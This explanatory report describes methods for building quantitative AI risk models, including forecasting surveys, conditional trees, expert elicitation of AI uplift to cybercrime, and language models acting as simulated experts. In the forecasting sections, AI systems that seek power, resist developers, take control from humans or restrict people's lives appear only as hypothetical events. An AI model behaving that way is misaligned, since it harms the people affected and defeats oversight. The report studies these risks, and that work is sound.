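A specialist's probability is useful only if the specialist and the builder have the same question in mind. Suppose a builder asks two specialists how likely AI training is to produce a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that itself pursues an objective. One says 20% and the other says 60%. The first may count only systems that search through possible actions and score them against a goal, while the second counts anything that behaves as if it had a goal. If a system that meets the broader definition has a one in three chance of meeting the narrower one, the two specialists agree. Averaging their answers would give 40%, which is wrong under either definition.

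The MTAIR team expected this problem with its own terms. Asking when HLMI will arrive is unhelpful if people understand the term differently or reject the concept. Researchers also disagree about what a mesa-optimiser is, and people who aren't already worried about mesa-optimisers often can't give a useful answer. A survey that excludes them will mostly record the opinions of people who are already worried.

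Specialists can also disagree about the arrows in a model. In one of the team's examples, a builder asks an expert how fast hardware will improve, and the expert replies that it depends on whether AI speeds up economic growth before HLMI arrives. The model then needs an arrow from growth to hardware, and two distributions for hardware progress instead of one. If the builder insisted on a single number, the model would leave out this dependence.

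### Sorting cards into piles

To find out how specialists think before asking them for numbers, David Manheim and two colleagues adapted a method called pile sorting from sociology and anthropology. It works as follows:

1. The interviewer lays out cards with terms related to AI and AI safety, and asks the participant to group them in any way that helps to explain the terms.
2. The participant moves the cards while talking through the reasons and any doubts. They can add cards for missing terms and duplicate a card that belongs in several groups.
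3. The interviewer asks what the terms mean to the participant, why certain cards belong together, how the groups relate and whether other people would agree.
4. The researchers compare their notes and the final groupings across participants, looking for conflicting ideas of the subject.

For example, one participant might put "deception" beside "mesa-optimiser", thinking of something an AI system learns to do, while another might put it beside "misuse", thinking of something people do with AI. The builder would then know not to ask both for "the probability of AI deception".

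The team ran internal trials in 2021, and no test with outside experts appears to have been published since. The team had not then worked out how to summarise the results, except through long qualitative discussion. With simple sorts, researchers can count how often participants put each pair of cards together. This is harder when participants duplicate cards and write new ones, because they are no longer all sorting the same set.

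Even a good summary would give a builder only part of the structure, because a pile shows that someone connects two terms but not which should be the parent of the other in a graph.

### Choosing the specialists

MTAIR proposed choosing experts separately for each question. Disputes about definitions would go to AI safety researchers and people in closely related fields, while other questions might go to machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. MTAIR also proposed putting some questions to several groups, to see whether their disagreements came from different ideas of how the subject works.

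The team distinguished people who are good at proposing models from people who are good at prediction. A leading specialist may know which variables matter but be poor at giving probabilities, while generalist forecasters may have the opposite strengths. The team was interested in combining the two groups. This seems sensible, but the forecasters would still depend on the specialists' choice of variables, so everyone's estimate would omit any cause that no specialist mentioned.

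### Doubt about the model itself

Some doubts apply across a model's variables. MTAIR called these *meta-uncertainties* and planned to include them explicitly. They cover the reliability of long-term forecasting and of expert elicitation, the choice of historical comparisons, cognitive biases, possible errors in the model's structure, and unknown unknowns. A user who distrusts long-term forecasts, for example, could place less confidence in all of the model's conclusions.

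The difficulty is deciding what to believe if the model's structure is wrong. Suppose the model gives a 6% chance of catastrophe and a user thinks it has a 50% chance of being structurally sound. The combined estimate is 3.5% if the user would otherwise believe 1%, and 13% if the user would otherwise believe 20%. Doubt about the structure can therefore move the estimate in either direction, and the user's fallback estimate has to come from outside the model.

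### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more structured approach tried by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. A *conditional tree* is a simplified Bayesian network that leads through a few yes/no events to one final question. In this study, the final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

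Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability for the final question, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best event, or joined several with AND or OR, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming that condition was met. The interviewer then repeated the process for two later dates. Afterwards, the researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions.

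The format imposed some structure. The original dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070 did not suit people who expected rapid progress, so the interviewers began letting participants choose their own. A few participants would not follow the format, and their ideas were hard or impossible for the researchers to turn into questions.

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each one's *value of information*, the amount by which the answer would be expected to reduce uncertainty about extinction. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes/no question with probability *p*, it is

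*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

which is zero when the answer is certain and highest when *p* is 50%. If *p* is the current probability of extinction, *q* is the chance of the event, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of extinction with and without it, then

value of information = *H*(*p*) − [*q* × *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)]

Dividing this by *H*(*p*) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 10%. If an event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise that estimate to 30%, learning whether it happens removes about 14% of the uncertainty. If the event has a 1% chance and would raise the estimate to 60%, learning whether it happens removes only 2.4%. Events therefore score well when they are both plausible and revealing, but interviewees tended to suggest dramatic and unlikely ones.

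Eight superforecasters first gave quick judgments on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. Colleagues who knew the specialists' views well stood in for them at this stage, but they were poor substitutes. The researchers had included one question drawn at random from those that both groups ranked low. It was about AI systems buying goods on their own, and the specialists themselves rated it the second most informative of the questions for 2030. A builder should be wary of guessing which variables a specialist will care about.

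In the main survey, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and a group of 11 concerned specialists put it at 17%. The table lists some of the events, how much each would multiply the two groups' estimates, and the share of uncertainty that each answer would remove.

| Event | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Uncertainty removed | Specialists: risk multiplied by | Uncertainty removed |
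|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money (by 2030) | 13 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| Experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap (by 2030) | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 23 | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power (by 2050) | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
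| No general AI system that is both highly capable and aligned (by 2070) | 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

Specialists raise their estimate on the condition that there is no aligned system by 2070, while superforecasters lower theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken this condition to mean that there would be no general AI at all. The condition covers both a world with no such AI and a world with only dangerous AI. Suppose two people agree that extinction has a 40% chance in the dangerous world and none in the other. If, given no aligned system, one thinks the dangerous world is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely, their answers will be 32% and 4%. Asking about each world separately would show that they agree about the danger.

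Only the superforecasters produced a true tree. Seven of them considered every combination of the first four events in the table and gave each of the 16 combinations a probability and a risk of extinction. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%. It rose about elevenfold if all four events happened and fell to about a third if none did. The specialists' results also appear as a tree-like diagram, but nobody asked the specialists about combinations, so their answers cannot show how one event changes what another implies about the risk.

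Two superforecasters had raised their estimates since the main survey, one from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say this could reflect recent events or the effect of thinking through the scenarios. If thinking through the scenarios was the cause, settling the structure can change estimates even without new evidence.

The rankings are fragile. The high score for the question about AI systems restricting people's lives came mainly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk a hundredfold. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. On average, the superforecasters rated the study's questions for 2030 nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, though nobody had chosen the popular questions to help predict extinction.

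As in MTAIR's map, the links in the trees need not be causal. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that specialists thought extinction more than twice as likely after a power-seeking incident as without one. Such an incident would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. A builder modeling policy should give these two effects separate arrows.

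Metaculus later used the trees in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series in which anyone can forecast the extinction question, four of the events, and the risk of extinction given each event.

### Where the disagreement lies

The same institute ran an eight-week *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views worked together to find the source of their disagreement. The 22 participants formed two groups, one of concerned specialists and one of sceptics, mostly superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups could summarise each other's arguments well but barely converged. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

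Short-term forecasts explained little of the gap. Even one of the best questions answerable by 2030 was expected to close it by only about 5%. The groups also largely agreed on the probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. In an integrated model, the largest dispute would therefore be in the modules that link powerful AI to loss of human control.

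Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the same thing in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break guests' arguments into premises and compare optimists with pessimists. About 40% of the basic disagreements about existential risk concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values, which leaves about 4% for definitions. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companionship, but that sample was too small to be sure.

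Both studies suggest that the dispute about existential risk is mostly over how the world works and what will happen, and less over what people want. The low figure for definitions is weaker evidence because speakers often left their definitions unstated, so the language models had to infer them. If two guests used "superintelligence" in different senses, the comparison could have recorded this as a disagreement about forecasts. The causal category also doesn't separate disagreements about which arrows to draw from disagreements about how strong an arrow is.

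### One model or several

Many structural disagreements can fit into one graph. Someone who thinks an arrow is missing can add it, and someone who thinks it is unnecessary can enter the same probability whatever the value of the extra parent. In the three-module example, the first safety specialist thought that failure depended only on the speed of the handover. Suppose a second specialist thinks the date matters too:

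| Case | Chance of this case | First specialist: chance of failure | Second specialist: chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early date, fast handover | 28% | 10% | 15% |
| Early date, slow handover | 12% | 2% | 4% |
| Late date, fast handover | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| Late date, slow handover | 42% | 2% | 1% |

Their overall estimates are almost the same, at 5.7% and 6.0%. But if the date were certain to be late, the first would lower the estimate to 4.4% and the second to 2.2%. The merged graph shows this disagreement about how much a later date helps, which the totals alone would hide, but it requires asking each specialist two more questions.

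Merging trees is harder when people divide the subject into different concepts. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes one person who explains a government's performance in two crises by "institutional competence", and another who treats each crisis separately. It recommends having each person forecast on the other's tree. If each person's answers there imply roughly their own overall estimate, and both respond to new evidence in similar ways, the builder can probably merge the trees. If not, each person can say what the other's tree is missing.

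The builder should keep separate versions when a specialist rejects a variable as meaningless, since a probability given under protest adds very little information. The builder should also keep them separate when a merged graph would need more combinations than anyone could judge carefully. A disagreement about what counts as a catastrophe calls for two output variables, because no probability can settle it. In each case, only the disputed modules need a second version. The others can stay shared as long as both versions define the quantities at the interfaces in the same way.

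## Eliciting numbers from specialists

After settling the variables and their wording, a builder still has to fill in the numbers. The research organisation SaferAI has developed a procedure for this, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out in six steps:

1. Select scenarios.
2. Build the chain of events that leads to harm in each one.
3. Set a baseline, the value of every parameter without AI.
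4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do.
5. Estimate the *uplift*, the change in a parameter caused by access to an AI system, measured against the baseline.
6. Propagate the separate estimates to a total.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied all six steps to cybercrime.

### Scenarios, baseline and indicators

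SaferAI's researchers combined types of attacker, target and method to get 560 possible scenarios. They kept nine, favouring those that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change noticeably with AI. Selecting for expected uplift makes sense in a search for dangers, but the average uplift across these nine would probably be too high an estimate for cybercrime as a whole.

For each scenario, the chain has four main factors:

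expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each of which assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Experts find a narrow step easier to judge than a whole attack, and the model builder can see which step holds attackers back. But splitting an attack into steps leaves out some routes, and experts may each picture a different method for the same step. Combining their numbers might then give an estimate for an attack that could never happen.

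The baseline comes from incident reports, police and industry statistics, and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years. If AI was already helping some attackers in those years, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal operations.

One specialist reviewed each baseline model. To test this kind of review, SaferAI's researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities in one model, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three, which is encouraging. But he called an estimate that they had raised from 50% to 85% "probably a little high" and suggested 60%, so a reviewer can notice an error without fully correcting it. The researchers published his comments on only the three altered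 values, so readers can't tell how often he objected to the unaltered ones.

The indicators are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems. Murray and colleagues considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Both had room for higher scores at the time, and the researchers could rank the tasks in each by difficulty. They assigned one benchmark to each parameter.

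### How the experts give their estimates

To estimate the uplift, SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over repeated and usually anonymous rounds.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the model and the evidence alone, then gives a first set of estimates with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers collect the answers and lead a discussion of the largest disagreements. Its purpose is to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.
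3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second set mathematically.

In a typical question, the expert supposes that a particular benchmark task is the hardest an AI system can solve, and estimates how likely a certain kind of criminal would be to succeed at a certain step with that system's help. The system is assumed to succeed at the task more than nine times in ten and to mostly fail at anything harder. The expert answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produces a rough curve relating benchmark performance to the parameter being estimated.

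For each question, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value. When experts must give a range for a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, they tend to make it too narrow. The protocol is meant to reduce this overconfidence by letting them choose the range first and then state their confidence in it.

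The same experts estimate every parameter in a model because thinking about one step helps them judge the next, and because each expert's answers then form a complete version of the model. This affects the result when the computer combines their answers. Suppose one expert gives 20% for each of two steps and another gives 60% for each. Their versions put the chance of passing both steps at 4% and 36%, which average 20%. Averaging their estimates at each step first would give 40% × 40%, or 16%.

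For a model with ten parameters and five levels of AI ability, each expert must give 50 four-part estimates per round. SaferAI's researchers reduce this load by not asking about uplift to any probability with a baseline of at least 85%. AI can raise such a probability to at most 100%, so omitting one step can miss an increase in risk of at most 18%. Omitting three steps could miss an increase of up to 63%.

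### From ranges to a distribution

SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers. For a probability, it uses the Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has a mean of *a* / (*a* + *b*) and, when both parameters are above 1, a peak at (*a* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 2). For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution stretched between a minimum and a maximum. Its mean is (minimum + 4 × peak + maximum) / 6.

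Suppose three experts each give a 90% confidence range for the same probability. The model builder treats the ends of each range as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Expert | Best guess | Range | Fitted *a* and *b* | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12.5% | 4% to 43% | 2 and 8 | 20% |
| Ben | 30% | 25% to 35% | 60 and 140 | 30% |
| Cleo | 50% | 32% to 68% | 10 and 10 | 50% |

Ana's mean is well above her best guess because her range extends much further above that guess than below it. Averaging the three best guesses would give 31%, while averaging the means gives 33%.

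Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, all the other steps together succeed 10% of the time, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The expected annual damage is then $20 million times the disputed probability. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and draws a value for the probability from that expert's distribution. Over many runs, the average damage is about $6.7 million a year, and 90% of the results fall between $1.5 million and $12.3 million.

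If the computer instead drew a value from each of the three experts in every run and averaged them, 90% of the results would fall between roughly $5 million and $8.6 million. The average would be the same, but the narrower range would hide the disagreement between Ana and Cleo.

The ranges that experts give describe uncertainty about an average. If an expert says that damage per attack is between $100,000 and $400,000, they expect the average to fall in that range, although a single attack might cost $50 million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that this approach probably leads to underestimates when rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, and recommends modelling those losses separately.

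It also limits what the final distribution can be used for. If an attack happens on average once in ten years and costs $1 billion, the expected damage is $100 million a year, and experts might be certain of that figure. SaferAI's model would then show a 100% chance that *expected* damage exceeds $50 million, even though the chance of losing more than that in any given year is only about 10%. A regulator with a limit on the damage in a single year would need a second simulation, in which attacks occur at random.

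Experts may not notice the difference between uncertainty about an average and variation across individual attacks. In SaferAI's published template, experts give the lowest and highest plausible value of "[event X]", and the model's builder has to replace that placeholder with "the average damage per attack". An expert who reads only "damage per attack" may give the range across individual attacks, which the model will then treat as uncertainty about the mean.

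### Results for nine kinds of cyber attack

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the Delphi study, and nine took part. These experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine risk models, in which criminals extort money from small companies. Language models playing the part of experts estimated the uplift for the other eight.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. When experts are weighted equally, the highest estimate then has a large influence on the average. If eight experts imply yearly damage of $10 million and the ninth implies $1 billion, the mean is $120 million, which eight of the nine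 think is far too high. In the study, the mean risk with AI similarly lay above the middle half of the distribution.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew that well-informed colleagues disagreed with them. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group's average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly took the disagreement into account. This tests consistency and can't show who was right, because the whole group might be wrong.

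A few answers look like mistakes. One expert set a parameter's value with AI at only a third of the baseline, and another gave the same value for every level of AI ability. A model builder could check for such answers automatically after the first round and ask the expert whether they were intended.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. Systems able to solve every task in both benchmarks would increase it further. No single factor explained the increase across the models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Uncertainty generally grew with AI ability. The models leave out any improvements defenders make to their methods in response, which would tend to make the estimates too high.

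The two decreases are somewhat suspect. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the earlier example, replacing Ana's range with a narrow one around the same best guess would lower her mean from 20% to about 12.5%, and the estimated risk would fall by more than a third. This is an interface mismatch between the baseline and the uplift, because people and language models expressed their uncertainty differently. The mismatch may also have reduced the apparent uplift in models where the total still rose.

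Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the models more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities, though the mismatch could affect comparisons too if it is larger in some scenarios than in others.

### From benchmark scores to real attacks

The method is weakest where it turns a benchmark score into a parameter. An expert has to imagine everything an AI system could do if a certain puzzle were the hardest it could solve, then judge how much this would help a criminal whose victims have defences.

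SaferAI tested the idea on a single step (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). The baseline chance that a criminal group would succeed at the step was 25%. Experts raised it to 30–35% for the AI systems of the time, and to 40–65% for a system that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. Their opinions differed widely. The organisers excluded two experts' answers after learning that they had misunderstood the question, a high rate for a workshop in which seven people answered every question.

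The wording may have contributed to the spread. The step in the risk model included both developing and deploying malicious software, but the question covered only creating it. An expert who took the question literally would probably give a higher number than one who had the full step in mind.

The later cyber models have further weaknesses. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so experts had to infer it from puzzles about software. Each parameter depends on one benchmark, even where several abilities matter. AI systems also don't solve tasks in exact order of difficulty, so the builder has to approximate the hardest task a system can solve. Finally, the curve ends at the hardest task, so two systems that can solve everything in the benchmark receive the same estimate, even if one is far more capable.

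Estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to the parameters assigned to it, or that the five tasks they chose from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. Asking two groups to estimate the same parameter, each using a different benchmark, would help separate these explanations.

In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues judge that benchmarks show whether an ability exists but are poor measures of how likely or harmful its use would be. Developers design most evaluations to run under simplified conditions and to be repeatable and easy to compare, while risk modelers need to know what happens against opponents who adapt. They describe expert elicitation as partly a way to compensate for this gap, and warn that relying on it too much moves the uncertainty into personal judgment. Participants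 wanted benchmarks built for particular risk scenarios and welcomed open-ended tests on realistic simulated networks.

More direct evidence could come from uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who attempt a task with and without AI. These studies are expensive and can only test existing systems, and nobody can run a realistic one on the most capable state hackers. A builder who wants estimates for future systems will therefore still need experts, but could show them the results of these studies as well as benchmark tasks.

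The builder could also describe an actual AI system to the experts and ask directly how much damage it would cause in a year. They could then take account of better defences and other effects that the chain omits. The answer wouldn't show which step contributes most to the risk, and each expert might have different attacks in mind. But the question is easy to ask, and the answer gives the builder a figure to compare with the model's total.

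### Giving better judges more weight

SaferAI gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, often called the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on "seed questions". The organisers know the answers to these questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not.

For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the first number, 45% between the first and second, 45% between the second and third, and 5% above the third. The organisers compare these expected shares *p* with the observed shares *s* over *N* questions by calculating

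2*N* × sum of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

They then convert the result into a calibration score, the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose there are 20 questions. If two correct answers fall below the expert's range, two above it and eight in each middle section, the expert scores about 0.62. If five fall in each of the four sections, the expert scores about 0.00014.

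The organisers multiply the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores vary so much that one or two experts can get nearly all the weight. In the earlier example, giving Cleo 70% of the weight, Ben 20% and Ana 10% would raise the average probability from 33% to 43% and the expected damage from $6.7 million to $8.6 million.

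Researchers have used the method in many fields, including nuclear safety. In comparisons, performance weights have generally done better than equal weights. The advantage is smaller when researchers test the weights on questions not used to set them, and statisticians have disagreed about how large it is.

For AI risk, the main difficulty is finding suitable seed questions. Questions about past losses from cybercrime would test an expert's knowledge of crime, and questions about unpublished benchmark results would test their knowledge of AI. But an expert could answer both kinds well and still misjudge how an AI system's abilities change what criminals achieve, which is the judgment that matters most.

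Unpublished uplift studies would make better seed questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes testing risk models by registering predictions about such studies in advance, and organisers could use the same predictions to score the experts. There would probably be few such studies, and an expert's record on today's systems might not carry over to much more capable ones. A cautious modeller could calculate the model's output twice, once weighting the experts equally and once weighting them by their scores. If the two outputs lead to different decisions, the choice of experts matters more than the average suggests.

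### What to record with each number

Anyone who later connects an expert's number to another module needs to know which question it answered. This record uses the information in Murray and colleagues' trial:

| What to record | Entry for the trial |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | The chance of success "in creating malware using the LLM", if a given task is the hardest it can solve |
| Conditions | The criminals have full access to the AI system and can use it with any tools; the earlier step has succeeded; the target is a large company |
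| Date | Published in March 2025, with OpenAI's o1 among the leading systems |
| Evidence shown | A 25% baseline from professional forecasters, and a description of each task |
| Answers | Every expert's first and final estimates, their reasons, and any exclusions with the grounds for them |

The conditions prevent arithmetic mistakes. Suppose the estimate with AI is 40%, and another team calculates that safeguards leave criminals with a 30% chance of getting full access. Multiplying the two gives 12%, which is less than the 25% that criminals achieve without AI. The correct figure is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 25%, or 29.5%. If the experts had already allowed for safeguards in their 40%, this calculation would also be wrong, because it would count the safeguards twice.

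Experts may stay close to any number they see first. If they saw a 25% baseline that forecasters later change to 15%, the model's builder can't subtract ten percentage points from every estimate. Some experts may have added to the baseline, others may have multiplied it, and others may have ignored it. If their written reasons don't show which they did, the builder has to ask them again.

Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each parameter, along with the evidence and level of confidence in them. Workshop participants generally wanted updates after real changes, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. With such a record, a maintainer could find every estimate that assumed the old conditions and ask the experts only those questions again.

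## Using language models to build graphs and supply estimates

Language models can help build a risk model by turning a written argument into a graph and by estimating the numbers that experts would otherwise supply. A builder has to check the graph and the estimates differently, because the graph should match what the author argued, even if the author was mistaken, while the estimates should be accurate about the world.

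### From an essay to a network

Valentin Jakob Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents a prototype called AMTAIR that automates part of what the MTAIR team did by hand. It has two stages:

1. A language model reads a text and lists its claims in ArgDown, a notation for mapping arguments. Each claim gets a name and a short definition, and the claims that affect it appear indented below.
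2. The software turns this list into questions about probabilities. The answers go into an extended notation, BayesDown, which holds what a program needs to draw a Bayesian network.

The thesis's second chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, illustrates this with wet grass. Rain and a sprinkler both make the grass wet, and rain also affects whether anyone turns on the sprinkler. In ArgDown, "rain" therefore appears twice, once under "wet grass" and once under "sprinkler". The network needs seven probabilities: one for rain, two for the sprinkler and four for the grass. For example, the grass has a 99% chance of being wet if it rains and the sprinkler is on, and a 1% chance if neither happens.

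The main test was the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which multiplies six probabilities to estimate the risk. Meyer reports that AMTAIR extracted this argument successfully and reduced weeks of work to minutes. But Carlsmith's report is unusually easy to convert because, as Meyer points out, it gives a number for each premise, explains the number and makes clear which premises depend on which. Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, which Meyer suggests as a later target, describes how humans might gradually lose control but doesn't list premises with probabilities.

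Meyer checked the extraction against MTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument and against independent extractions done by hand. Meyer considers the extraction still imperfect and the validation preliminary. Even a thorough comparison would be hard to interpret, because two careful readers can draw different graphs from the same text. A builder would need several human-drawn graphs to see whether the software's graph differs from them more than they differ from one another.

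One quick check is to recalculate the author's total from the extracted numbers. The list of Carlsmith's six probabilities in Meyer's second chapter fails this check, since they multiply to about 6.4% but the chapter gives the total as 5%. The software may not have produced this list, which is in a background chapter, but the same check would catch an extraction error.

Arrows are harder to check. Someone might write, "The grass is wet, so it probably rained," which argues from effect to cause. AMTAIR is meant to produce a causal graph, so the language model must detect this and draw the arrow from rain to wet grass. Otherwise, the graph will have the same problem as MTAIR's evidential arrows and will predict the effects of policies incorrectly.

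### When the text gives no number

Most arguments about AI risk contain far fewer numbers than a network needs. Suppose an author writes that AI systems trained on long tasks will probably seek power unless developers monitor them closely. "Seeks power" then has two parents, long tasks and monitoring, and needs four probabilities, one for each combination. The sentence describes one of them only as "probably", implies that a second is lower, and gives no information about the other two, which are for systems trained on short tasks.

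The builder could leave the gaps open or have the language model fill them. Turning "probably" into 70% is a guess about what the author meant. The two numbers for short tasks would be the language model's own estimates, and calling them the author's view would be a mistake. This matters most when someone compares two authors. If the same language model fills most of the gaps in both graphs, the authors may appear to agree on points that neither discussed.

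A builder can avoid this by labelling each number as stated, translated from words or supplied by the language model. Running the network with high and low values for the supplied numbers would then show whether the conclusion comes from the text.

### SaferAI's simulated experts

Murray and colleagues used language models as experts because their nine cyber models needed thousands of estimates. They wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and gave each one to a separate copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the parameter's baseline. The prompt told the language model to break the benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, and consider what its range implied before giving a final answer. In early trials, a second round in which the simulated experts saw the panel's combined answers made little difference to quality, so the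 researchers used only one round. A human specialist reviewed all the results for implausible values.

For the ransomware model for small companies, simulated experts can be compared directly with nine human experts who estimated the same parameters. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The increase in total risk based on their estimates was also much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

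The gap can grow so large because errors multiply. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of what it should be, an elevenfold error. Close agreement on most parameters therefore does not guarantee a similar total.

The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder benchmark task, although the prompt said that the AI system could solve all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have been responding to each task's relevance to the attack, or that the researchers may have ranked the tasks wrongly. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates.

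The human experts' uncertainty about the total grew as the AI systems became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has observed the most capable ones. The simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern, so a model that relies on their estimates may look equally reliable for today's systems and for much more advanced ones.

Otter Quarks and others at SaferAI studied the method separately. Jackson and colleagues describe the resulting estimates as internally coherent and plausible in direction, but say that nobody has yet shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. Coherence is a weak test of absolute accuracy, because a panel that halved every quantity would still rank the scenarios sensibly.

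### Tests with known answers

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested a panel of five simulated experts on questions similar to those in a risk model but with checkable answers. They took the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one at a time and had the panel predict it from the rest. Fritz also contributed to SaferAI's cyber report, so this is not a fully independent test of the method.

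With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the panels' predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Two of the three benchmarks came out after the language models' training data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the results.

Most of the accuracy came from knowing the names of the AI agents. When the researchers concealed both the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on two benchmarks was negative. So the language models use relevant evidence, but it was mostly about which AI systems are good at hacking puzzles, and judging how much such a system would help a criminal gang is a different skill. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as future systems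 may be. The panelists' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then used language models to repeat three studies that had relied on human experts. In SaferAI's earlier trial on malware, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. For the later ransomware model, both language models gave probabilities close to the human medians. On the number of attackers and attempts, GPT-5.1 was also fairly close to the humans, while Claude Opus 4.1 predicted more uplift from highly capable AI than they did.

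Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower quantities than the same human experts, so the direction of the error can depend on the language model. The direction may also depend on the measure, since Lorenz and Fritz compared medians, while SaferAI's comparison of total risk used means, which a few very high human estimates can pull upwards.

Expert personas add less variety than their number suggests. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the panelists saw a summary of one another's answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five personas on one language model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and a builder who wants diversity should use language models from several developers.

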